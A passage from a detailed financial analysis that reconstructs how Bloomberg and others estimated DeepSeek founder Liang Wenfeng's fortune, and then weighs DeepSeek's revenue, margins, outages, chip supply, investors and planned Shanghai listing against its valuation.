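| With a 5% discount | $37.1 billion | $38.8 billion | $55.1 billion |
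| With $3 billion deducted | $36.0 billion | $37.8 billion | $55.0 billion |
| Bloomberg's figure | $36 billion | about $37.9 billion | $55 billion |

Deducting $3 billion matches all three figures. The 5% discount matches only November and is about $1 billion too high in the other two columns. Rounding could just about explain the difference in July, but only if the stake was rounded up from 77.5% and the company's value from $49.5 billion.

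Bloomberg's reason for deducting the money is less clear. A person who swaps $3 billion of cash for $3 billion of shares is as rich as before. If Liang borrowed the money, he owes $3 billion and the deduction is correct, but Bloomberg would need some evidence of the loan. If he paid out of savings that Bloomberg had never counted, the deduction understates his fortune by $3 billion, and an $86 billion valuation would give him $58 billion.

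Several adjustments could also cancel each other out. A 5% discount and a $3 billion deduction would leave about $52 billion in November, and $3 billion in other assets would bring the total back to $55 billion. With the same discount and deduction, the July figure would require about $2 billion in other assets. That isn't impossible, but the single deduction is a simpler explanation.

### Two billionaires' small stakes

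The personal stakes in Faisal's story allow another test. Robin Zeng's 0.18%, worth $154.6 million, has already helped confirm that Bloomberg used a valuation of about $86 billion. Zhong Shanshan, who founded the bottled water company Nongfu Spring and first invested in the June round, has 0.08%, worth $70.6 million.

At a valuation of $86 billion, the published values of Zeng's and Zhong's shares equal 0.180% and 0.082% of DeepSeek, which round to the published stakes of 0.18% and 0.08%. If Bloomberg had applied a 5% discount, the same values would require stakes of 0.189% and 0.086%, which it would have published as 0.19% and 0.09%. So these two values include no discount. Bloomberg may treat an investor's shares in a news story differently from a founder's in the index, but the lack of a discount here is one more reason to prefer the deduction.

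Zhong's stake adds little to the evidence from Zeng's about the company's valuation, because 0.08% is a less precise figure, consistent with any valuation from about $83 billion to $94 billion. Neither stake is evidence that $86 billion was the right valuation, since Bloomberg would have used that figure to calculate what both stakes were worth.

Zeng's personal DeepSeek shares are worth less than 0.3% of his fortune, and Zhong's are worth about 0.1% of his. The Hurun Research Institute, which publishes a yearly list of China's richest people, put Zeng's fortune at $57.3 billion and Zhong's at $61 billion in October, according to *深度求索创始人梁文锋以417亿美元身家首次跻身中国富豪榜前十* (2026), a report from the Chinese service of the Russian agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社).

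According to Faisal, at least five Chinese billionaires besides Liang have personal stakes in DeepSeek, and others are involved through their companies. Five of the other nine entries in Hurun's top ten have some link to DeepSeek's investors. Zhong and Zeng bought shares themselves, as did the companies founded by Ma Huateng (Tencent), He Xiangjian (Midea) and Ding Lei (NetEase).

### High-Flyer and the employees' shares

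Liang also co-owns the hedge fund High-Flyer. Bloomberg values a hedge fund firm by comparing it with publicly traded ones, whose market value is some fraction of the money they manage. Morin reports that Bloomberg lowers the valuation by 25% if the firm's results depend on one person, and that it ignores fee income and any money the owner has personally invested in the funds.

High-Flyer managed about $10 billion at the end of 2025. If listed fund managers were worth 10% of the money they manage (a made-up ratio), the firm would be worth $1 billion, or $750 million after the 25% discount. Liang's stake would be worth less, because he owns only part of the firm. A stake of about that size is consistent with the reconstruction of the $55 billion. Deducting $3 billion from the DeepSeek stake already gives $55.0 billion, so a High-Flyer stake worth much more than $500 million would normally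 have rounded the published figure up to $56 billion.

This method could miss much of Liang's money. High-Flyer's past profits were large enough to pay for thousands of chips and, directly or indirectly, probably for much of his 20 billion yuan investment in June. The money he has left from those profits is the kind of private holding that Bloomberg leaves out when it cannot verify it.

The estimate could also include shares that will end up with DeepSeek's employees. Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en together hold 75.3% of the company, but Bloomberg credits Liang with only 67.4%. The other 7.9%, worth about $6.8 billion at Bloomberg's valuation, belongs to other partners in Ningbo Cheng'en. Some of these partners may be holding shares for employees, which Bloomberg's estimate would already exclude.

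Bloomberg probably did not deduct the missing $3 billion to account for employee options that DeepSeek has promised but not yet turned into shares. 虎嗅网 reported an employee pool equal to 5% of the company at the time of the first round. If DeepSeek issued new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged company, Liang's stake would fall from 67.4% to about 64%, and at an unchanged valuation he would lose $2.9 billion. That is close to the missing amount, but the same deduction would leave the July estimate about $1 billion too high, just as a 5% discount would.

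### From $1 billion to $55 billion

Before June 2026, every estimate of Liang's fortune came from multiplying a guess at the company's value by his stake, which was fairly well known. Hurun added him to its global list in early 2025. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder debuts on Hurun Global Rich List above OpenAI counterpart* puts his fortune at nearly three times that of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had 13 billion yuan. Liang's fortune was therefore somewhat less than 39 billion yuan, or about $5 billion.

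Forbes's first estimate was far lower, but it later raised it. Its live ranking put Liang's fortune at $1 billion in July 2025, when it valued DeepSeek at about 7.2 billion yuan, according to 钛媒体's *梁文锋财富飙升至近400亿美元，跻身全球富豪榜前50名* (2026). Forbes's list of China's 100 richest people for the same year gave him $11.5 billion. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted what appears to be the text of that list, which says that analysts and investors thought DeepSeek was worth 5% to 10% of OpenAI's $300 billion valuation, and that Forbes used $15 billion, the bottom of that range. An 84.29% stake would then be worth $12.6 billion, or $11.4 billion after the 10% discount Forbes normally applies to private companies, which is close to the published figure.

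Bloomberg's estimate of Liang's fortune had reached $16.7 billion by the time of DeepSeek's first funding round. If nearly all of that was DeepSeek shares, Bloomberg was valuing the company at about $20 billion. Once a real price was available, the three publishers' estimates moved much closer together.

| Date | Publisher | Liang's fortune | DeepSeek's valuation behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Hurun | about $5 billion | Unknown |
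| July 2025 | Forbes | $1 billion | About $1 billion |
| 2025 list of China's richest | Forbes | $11.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Until mid-July 2026 | Bloomberg | $16.7 billion | About $20 billion (calculated) |
| Mid-July 2026 | Bloomberg | $36 billion | $50 billion |
| 27 July 2026 | Forbes | $39.5 billion | Probably about $52 billion |
| October 2026 | Hurun | $41.7 billion | About $51 billion (calculated) |
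| Late November 2026 | Bloomberg | $55 billion | $86 billion |

Hurun's October figure of $41.7 billion is $13 billion below Bloomberg's November one, mainly because it uses an older valuation. Dividing it by Liang's 81.65% stake gives $51 billion, which is the June valuation. Hurun published its list on 27 October, three weeks before the second round appeared in the registry. Hurun does not seem to have deducted the $3 billion.

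Forbes's July figure probably comes from the June valuation too. Taking 81.65% of $52 billion and subtracting 10% leaves $38.2 billion, and High-Flyer or other assets could account for the remaining $1.3 billion. 钛媒体 links the figure to a valuation of about 400 billion yuan, but Liang's stake would then have been worth about $48 billion, and Forbes would have needed to discount it by almost a fifth.

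BestBrokers, a financial research firm, compared Forbes's live rankings from July 2025 and July 2026 and found that Liang's fortune had grown by 3,850%, the fastest of 3,356 billionaires. That figure, the most dramatic in the coverage, depends almost entirely on Forbes's low starting point. Measured from Forbes's other 2025 estimate, $11.5 billion, the growth was about 240%. Nobody had bought a DeepSeek share between the two 2025 estimates, so the tenfold increase from one to the other reflected only a change in Forbes's opinion.

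### How the valuation changes the fortune

Each $1 billion increase in DeepSeek's valuation adds $674 million to Liang's fortune. The table keeps the $3 billion deduction and converts yuan at 6.67 to the dollar.

| DeepSeek's valuation | Value of Liang's 67.42% | After deducting $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $57.3 billion (a third below Bloomberg's) | $38.7 billion | $35.7 billion |
| $86 billion | $58.0 billion | $55.0 billion |
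| 605.5 billion yuan ($90.8 billion) | $61.2 billion | $58.2 billion |
| 615.5 billion yuan ($92.3 billion) | $62.2 billion | $59.2 billion |

If the round raised 105.5 billion yuan, as seems likely, Bloomberg's rounding lowered its estimate of Liang's fortune by about $3 billion, roughly as much as the deduction did. Correcting both would raise the estimate to about $61 billion.

If DeepSeek's valuation were one third lower, Liang's fortune would be almost exactly what it was in July. Correcting for the average overvaluation in Gornall and Strebulaev's study of American companies would lower the valuation by about that much, although the evidence on investors' rights suggests a smaller correction for DeepSeek.

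Bloomberg may change its estimate before DeepSeek sells more shares. Morin reports that Bloomberg adjusts the values of private companies daily as comparable companies or stock indexes move. When the $55 billion figure appeared, the S&P 500 had just fallen into a correction as investors questioned the prices of AI companies, according to Faisal.

### Richest among whom?

Bloomberg calls Liang the world's richest creator of AI models. It compared only people whose companies mainly build AI models and get most of their revenue directly from them. The Business Times notes that this leaves out diversified groups such as Alibaba and Tencent, along with data centre and chip companies. The Straits Times lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Page of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk among those excluded.

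These people's companies are important developers of AI models, except for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. The same rule excludes ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, whose fortune Bloomberg put at $92.8 billion in June. ByteDance develops some of China's most popular AI products but earns most of its money from advertising. So Liang is the richest founder of a company that does little besides AI models, but the title doesn't show who has made the most money from AI.

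Liang is well ahead of the others in that group. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has about $25.5 billion, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has $21.6 billion. But The Straits Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each in July, more than ten times DeepSeek's valuation in November.

Liang's fortune is larger than Brockman's or Amodei's because he owns much more of his company. Anthropic's seven founders hold only about 1% of the company each, according to 凤凰网, because they divided their shares among themselves and then sold large parts of the company to pay for computers. A 1% stake in DeepSeek would be worth $860 million. Liang's stake could fall to about 30% and his fortune would still match Brockman's, or to 25% and it would match Amodei's.

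Chinese founders have usually been diluted just as heavily. Tang Jie of Zhipu, a listed competitor of DeepSeek, directly holds 7.4% of that company. Zhu Yiming holds about 2.66% of the memory-chip maker CXMT, whose market value for a time exceeded Tencent's. Liang avoided this dilution because High-Flyer's profits funded DeepSeek when its shares would have been cheap, and he sold none to outsiders until the company's valuation was high.

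Comparing Liang with Amodei alone also leaves out the wealth of Anthropic's six other founders. BestBrokers found the same growth rate for all seven, which suggests they own similar amounts. If each has about as much as Amodei, they have roughly $150 billion together, nearly three times Liang's fortune.

The three fortunes are also based on different kinds of price. Amodei's rose from $7.98 billion in July to $21.6 billion after Anthropic listed in November, so it now changes daily with the stock market. Brockman's is the same $25.5 billion as in July, so Bloomberg may not have revalued his OpenAI shares since then. Liang's is based on the price about 30 chosen investors agreed to pay for 17% of DeepSeek. His lead leaves considerable room for error, though, since DeepSeek would have to lose about half its value before he fell below Brockman's current figure.

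### What he could turn into cash

DeepSeek sold new shares in both rounds, so the investors' money went to the company. Liang received none of it and paid in about 20 billion yuan himself. He controls how DeepSeek spends the money, but he can't simply distribute it to shareholders, because Chinese companies can normally pay dividends only out of profits.

He could sell some of his own shares privately. None of the reports mentions a rule against it, although his agreements with investors may contain one. Selling 2% of DeepSeek at Bloomberg's valuation would bring in about $1.7 billion, or roughly $1.4 billion after the 20% tax China normally charges individuals on such gains. Demand for shares in the second round suggests he would find buyers for a stake that size.

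Liang would probably have to accept a much lower price to sell his whole stake. Outside investors have paid about 136.5 billion yuan ($20 billion) for DeepSeek shares in the two rounds combined, and his shares are worth nearly three times that on paper. A founder who wants to leave is also a bad sign for a company that depends on him. A bank might lend him part of the shares' value, with the shares as collateral, but it might demand repayment if their price fell.

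A Shanghai listing, which The Information reported could happen in 2027, would give the shares a daily price, but the usual three-year restriction would keep Liang from selling until 2030. The listing would also dilute his stake again, to about 61% if DeepSeek issued new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company.

Until then, his spending money has to come mainly from High-Flyer and whatever savings he has left after June. 凤凰网 reported that eight of nine High-Flyer investment products were showing losses for 2026 by July.

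## Whether DeepSeek's business and its peers support the price

Liang's paper fortune will last only if DeepSeek earns enough to justify what its investors paid. They valued the company at about 91 times a year's revenue, by the most favourable measure of that revenue. Even that measure is uncertain, because DeepSeek has published no accounts and people close to the company gave reporters the figure while it was raising money.

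### From 475 million yuan to a billion dollars a year

DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) from January to July 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, which cites two people who know the company's finances. That was roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, which would therefore have been about 48 million yuan.

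Fast-growing companies often quote a run rate instead, which is the revenue from a recent month or so scaled up to a full year. In mid-July The Information put DeepSeek's at $400 million to $500 million, according to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). Two people with direct knowledge told The Information that it had reached $1 billion by 24 September. Liang himself gave investors that figure, according to The News International's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek hits $1 billion annualized revenue run rate* (2026). He is in a position to know the figure, but he was also selling shares to those investors.

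The July run rate and the seven-month total are hard to reconcile. A rate of $400 million a year comes to $33 million a month, nearly half of DeepSeek's revenue from January to July. Both figures can be right only if revenue jumped at the end of the period. In *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍*, a report on the financial news site 华尔街见闻, 张 goes too far by treating the total as confirmation of the run rate. Whoever calculated the run rate may have extrapolated from an unusually good week or counted credit that customers had bought but not yet used.

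Growth between July and September is easier to explain, because DeepSeek raised its prices on 17 August. It sells access to its models through an API, which lets other companies' software use a model and pay by the token (a fragment of a word). The price of a million tokens of output from V4-Flash, the smaller model, rose from 2 yuan to 9 yuan at busy times and 4.5 yuan at quiet ones. For V4-Pro, it rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at busy times and $1.98 at quiet ones. A customer whose usage stayed the same therefore paid more than twice as much for output even at quiet times, so the price rise alone could account for most of the doubling in revenue. The doubling also suggests that customers did not leave in large numbers, at least in the first five weeks.

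The table divides the 605.5 billion yuan valuation by each measure of revenue, at 6.67 yuan to the dollar.

| Measure of revenue | Revenue for a year | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | about 48 million yuan | about 12,700 |
| January to July 2026, scaled up to 12 months | 814 million yuan | 744 |
| Run rate in mid-July 2026 | 2.7 to 3.3 billion yuan | 182 to 227 |
| Run rate in September 2026 | 6.67 billion yuan | 91 |

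Bloomberg's $86 billion valuation would lower the last multiple to 86. Leaving out the cash raised in the second round lowers it to 75.

Usage has grown since September, but it is a poor guide to income. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, V4.1-Flash handled 33.6 trillion tokens in the week of 19 to 25 October, more than any other model, according to 中国新闻周刊's *一个月崩了8次，活儿都没法干了* (2026). Its predecessor had handled 7.22 trillion in a week at the end of July. At V4-Flash's August prices, 33.6 trillion tokens could bring in between 1.7 million yuan, if all were repeated input at quiet times, and 302 million yuan, if all were output at busy times. Other companies can also run the open-weight models and sell access to them, so DeepSeek may have earned none of this money.

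### Margins, losses and 11 billion yuan of computing

DeepSeek's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was 44.6% in the first seven months, and 82.9% on API sales alone. The company-wide margin is slightly above OpenAI's 39% and well below the 63% that Anthropic expects for 2026. 张 concludes that DeepSeek is well ahead, but this compares its API margin with the other two companies' overall margins.

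The gap between DeepSeek's two margins probably comes from its free chatbot. If all revenue came from the API, serving API customers cost about 81 million yuan, out of total direct costs of about 263 million. The chatbot is the most likely source of the other 182 million.

張's report also describes the net loss as narrowing, but it compares 935 million yuan for all of 2025 with 715 million for a later period of only seven months. The average monthly loss grew from 78 million yuan to 102 million.

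The loss still looks small beside the roughly 11 billion yuan that DeepSeek spent on AI infrastructure in the same seven months, up from 1.2 billion in all of 2025. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) notes that subtracting this spending from revenue does not give the loss, because accounts spread the cost of equipment over the years it is in use. Revenue of 475 million yuan and a loss of 715 million imply total expenses of about 1.2 billion, assuming DeepSeek had little other income. Nearly 10 billion yuan of the spending had therefore not yet been counted as an expense. Spread over five years, it would add about 2 billion yuan a year to costs.

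September's revenue could cover that, since a 44.6% margin on an annual run rate of 6.67 billion yuan is about 3 billion yuan. But if DeepSeek spent all 105.5 billion yuan from the second round on equipment that lasts five years, the equipment would cost about 21 billion yuan a year, more than three times the September run rate.

DeepSeek's computing capacity is much less clear than its spending. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost 15 million yuan in China when the second round began. At that price, 11 billion yuan would buy about 730 servers, or fewer than 6,000 chips. DeepSeek spent some of the money on renting machines, so it may have bought far fewer. The 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia is a reported plan.

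In October DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its models, along with accounts showing revenue of $38 per chip per hour, according to a headline listed with 第一财经's *AI进化速递丨DeepSeek又崩了，官方回应* (2026). At that rate, a chip running around the clock would bring in about $333,000 a year, and about 3,000 chips would bring in the entire $1 billion. The $38 probably describes a busy chip serving paying customers. DeepSeek also needs many chips to train new models and many to answer free users, and these earn nothing directly.

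### What investors paid for OpenAI and Anthropic

The two American companies had much lower multiples. The table uses the valuations that The Straits Times reported in July and the run rates that 智东西 relays from Bloomberg and CNBC.

| Company | Valuation | Revenue run rate | Multiple | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 605.5 billion yuan ($90.8 billion), second round | $1 billion, September 2026 | 91 | Private round |
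| OpenAI | close to $1 trillion, July 2026 | $40 billion, August 2026 | about 25 | Private |
| Anthropic | close to $1 trillion, July 2026 | over $65 billion, August 2026 | about 15 | Private; listed since November |

At OpenAI's multiple, DeepSeek would need about $3.6 billion in yearly revenue to justify its price. At Anthropic's it would need $5.9 billion.

Anthropic's multiple has probably risen since. The rise in Dario Amodei's fortune since July suggests a much higher share price, although Bloomberg may also have changed its estimate of his stake. Anthropic's revenue figures are better supported than DeepSeek's. 第一财经 listed Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualized, which is consistent with a run rate of just over $65 billion in August.

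Investors normally pay a higher multiple for faster growth, which is the usual defence of a price like DeepSeek's. If its revenue doubled twice more, its multiple would fall to about 23. But Anthropic's revenue grew 46% in a single quarter, from $11.5 billion to $16.8 billion, and that increase was more than five times DeepSeek's annual revenue. DeepSeek is growing faster, from a very small base and partly through a price rise that it can't repeat many times.

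The table leaves out Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax because no valuation and revenue figure from the same months were available for them. They would be a fairer comparison, since all three are Chinese developers that face the same restrictions on American chips. Zhipu and MiniMax also have daily share prices set by public trading, whereas DeepSeek's investors needed its permission to buy in. Those share prices are also distorted, because early investors sold heavily when their lock-ups ended. MiniMax responded to the report on DeepSeek's revenue within a day by announcing that its own run rate had risen 500%, according to 钛媒体's *烧钱与营收并进，DeepSeek被曝前七个月收入4.75亿元*. Without the starting figure, that growth rate can't be used to calculate a revenue multiple.

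### A bet on future models

Some of the investors told the Chinese magazine Caijing, as relayed by 凤凰网科技, that current cash flow is a poor basis for valuing a model developer. They said the price depends on how good its future models are and whether it reaches artificial general intelligence.

Simple arithmetic shows how optimistic an investor has to be. Suppose that in five years DeepSeek will be worth either $1 trillion, roughly what each of the American companies was worth in July, or nothing. An investor who wants 20% a year needs $90.8 billion to grow to about $226 billion on average, so the chance of the $1 trillion outcome has to be about 23%. It has to be higher if DeepSeek sells more shares in the meantime. Allowing for the many possible outcomes between the two extremes would lower it, since even a moderately successful company could be worth $90 billion.

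Some of the optimism about DeepSeek deserves no weight. In August, a document that appeared to be pitch material for the round suggested that DeepSeek could match Tencent's market value within three years. Many readers online called it an obvious fake, according to 钛媒体, though at least one commentator disagreed.

The better evidence for the buyers is that DeepSeek produces good models cheaply. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found in early August that V4-Flash was the cheapest model in the world to run, costing 1/105 as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 华尔街见闻 reported. DeepSeek has since raised its prices but still charges far less than its rivals. A million output tokens cost at most $3.96 with V4-Pro, compared with $15 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $25 with Claude Opus 5.

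This gap may leave DeepSeek room to raise its prices further. If it could charge Kimi K3's price without losing any customers, its revenue would nearly quadruple and its multiple would fall to about OpenAI's. But many of those customers chose DeepSeek because it was cheap, and some would leave.

The company also depends on a small staff. It had about 300 employees in September, when it announced 150 more openings, and ByteDance and Xiaomi had recently hired away some of its researchers, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026). Retaining staff is one of the stated uses of the new money.

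### Open weights and low prices

The most obvious objection to the price is that DeepSeek gives away its main product, V4. Other companies can sell access to it without paying DeepSeek, which limits what DeepSeek can charge. In October, DeepSeek also released its software for running models, which made its low costs easier to copy.

The 82.9% API margin, which predates the price rise, partly answers this objection. DeepSeek was already charging several times what it cost to serve customers, and most of them apparently stayed when it raised prices. Rivals may need time to run the models as efficiently as DeepSeek does. But a margin that high gives them a reason to try, and five weeks of revenue at the new prices is too short a test.

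Liang's priorities add to the doubt. In July DeepSeek's managers told potential investors that the company would keep working on advanced research rather than short-term commercial projects, according to 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026). A month later DeepSeek raised its prices severalfold. This is compatible with the research plan because a laboratory also needs income, but investors without votes have to trust that Liang will still want revenue once he has their money.

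### Outages

DeepSeek's status page recorded eight outages between 2 October and 3 November, according to 中国新闻周刊, and another followed on 7 November. After an outage of nearly five hours on 15 October, the company refunded a week of API spending as credit. At the September run rate, a week of revenue is about 128 million yuan, so if most revenue came from the API, the refund was worth more than a quarter of what DeepSeek had earned from January to July.

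The 47 hours that the magazine's subheading pairs with the eight outages is a projection for a full year. The V4.1-Flash API was available 99.46% of the time from August to October, which means about 12 hours without service in those three months. Counts of outages also vary with what the reporter includes. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek服务已恢复，今年以来至少已有10次大范围故障* (2026) found at least ten large ones in 2026 up to 3 November, along with more frequent spells of slow service.

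中国新闻周刊 blames the service failures on growing demand and a shortage of computing power, which DeepSeek's low prices make worse. Too much demand is arguably a better problem than too little, and the second funding round could pay for more chips, but more chips may not be enough. 李王明卉, an associate professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told the magazine that failures under heavy load can also come from how a company routes traffic, separates its services and prepares backups. An engineer at another Chinese company said that when the website and the API fail together, every product built on DeepSeek stops too. Businesses that pay for reliability could move to a more expensive supplier for that reason alone.

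### American chips and Huawei's

US export controls are an older problem for DeepSeek. Nvidia servers cost it several times what they cost abroad, so it can't train as large a model as an American rival can for the same money.

DeepSeek is responding by reducing its need for American chips. V4 runs on Huawei's chips, and the planned cluster in Inner Mongolia would greatly increase DeepSeek's supply of chips. The export controls could even help DeepSeek in China, because customers there that can buy only Huawei chips need models that run well on them. But V4's weights are public, so Huawei and its customers can use the model without buying anything from DeepSeek.

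字母榜 also cites foreign reports that DeepSeek is designing its own chip. The column says development usually takes 18 to 24 months and puts the one-off cost of designing a chip that Chinese factories can make at about 3 billion yuan, only 3% of the second round. Large-scale production would cost far more, and a project that began in mid-2026 would not normally produce a chip before 2028.

### Buyers with other reasons to invest

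Strategic investors may accept a poor return on their shares if the relationship helps their main business. Among these investors, according to 第一财经, internet companies have users, telecom operators sell cloud services to businesses, and phone and appliance makers control the devices on which people might use a model. As in the first round, Tencent wants an edge over Chinese rivals, and CATL wants to sell power equipment to data centres.

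Open weights weaken this argument for the buyers as well, because Tencent, China Mobile and vivo could use DeepSeek's models without owning a share. The stake is worth extra to them only if it brings something the public does not get, such as early access to new models or help from DeepSeek's engineers, and no report describes such a promise.

As in the first round, financial investors paid the same price per share as strategic buyers, which suggests that strategic buyers did not push the price up. Monolith's 7.5 billion yuan investment in the second round is especially useful evidence because the firm has inside knowledge of a direct competitor, Moonshot. According to 钛媒体, Monolith made its name as a Moonshot investor. Fund managers have other reasons to buy a famous company, including fees and reputation, but they eventually have to show their backers a profit.

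State support is another reason to expect a higher value. State investors bought about 4.7% of the company in the second round, and 字母榜 guessed in July that DeepSeek wanted more of them. Their backing makes DeepSeek less likely to run out of money or have trouble getting permission to list. But the state would not necessarily protect the share price, and some state investors may care more about a Chinese supply of advanced models than about their return.

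### The market fall in November

Doubts about AI companies drove American share prices down in November, but buyers had agreed to DeepSeek's price by October. Only the registry entry dates from November, so the "November valuation" does not reflect market conditions that month.

The round was very well timed for DeepSeek, which has the cash whatever happens to share prices. That security was one of its reported motives for enlarging the round. At the January-to-July rate of spending on infrastructure, 105.5 billion yuan would last more than five years, though DeepSeek plans to spend much faster. Its investors have less protection. If a lasting fall in share prices cut OpenAI's multiple from 25 to 15, DeepSeek would need about $6 billion in revenue, instead of $3.6 billion, to justify its price on that comparison.

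### The plan to list in Shanghai

A stock market listing would test the price. On 17 June the Shanghai Stock Exchange made listing easier by opening its STAR Market to AI model developers with little revenue and no profit. Applicants need an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan, according to Shen, in *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*. DeepSeek's valuation is about 150 times that. Applicants must also have at least one model in large-scale use, according to Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026). 字母榜 thought the rule fit DeepSeek so closely that it could have been written for the company.

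By July DeepSeek was working with accountants to finish its financial reports by the end of December, so it could file for an IPO at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 华尔街见闻's *报道：Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO*. On 9 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, one of China's largest brokers. CITIC had started examining the company but had not yet signed the formal agreement to prepare it for listing, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026). Later that month 严文韬, a former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, became DeepSeek's first chief financial officer.

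In October TechNode, citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek would restructure after the funding round and might list in early 2027. In November 第一财经 still gave the end of 2026 for the filing and 2027 for the debut. As 杨 (2026) notes in *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO*, a Chinese company must normally register a period of preparation with its broker before it applies. This usually takes at least three months. The broker must also finish its checks before the exchange reviews the application, so a debut in early 2027 would require every step to go quickly. The size and price of the offering were still undecided in September, and neither DeepSeek nor CITIC Securities commented.

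CITIC also has money at stake, because its investment arm bought into the second round. The broker would have to vouch for the company's statements in the listing while a sister company stood to gain from a high share price. Brokers in China often invest in companies they bring to market, and STAR Market rules generally make them buy some shares in the offering. Those rules are meant to discourage overpricing, because a broker that buys at the offering price loses money if the shares fall. CITIC's earlier investment has the opposite effect, because it gains from a higher offering price.

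A prospectus would replace much of the guesswork about the business. The full rule, which the exchange published under its Chinese name, 上海证券交易所, requires an AI developer to show:

- its number of users or installed devices, and how heavily customers have recently used its models
- its rankings in major model tests over the past year, and in downloads from AI developer communities
- its plan for earning money, and the risk that sales fall short
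- whether experienced professional investors own shares

The ordinary listing rules also require audited accounts, normally for three years and the latest part-year. If DeepSeek files at the end of December, those accounts will probably end in June or September. Accounts ending in June would leave out the August price rise, and therefore most of the growth that supports the $1 billion run rate.

Chinese rules also require a company to disclose who bought new shares in the 12 months before it applied, what they paid and how the parties set the price. Both of DeepSeek's rounds would fall within that period if it filed by the spring of 2027.
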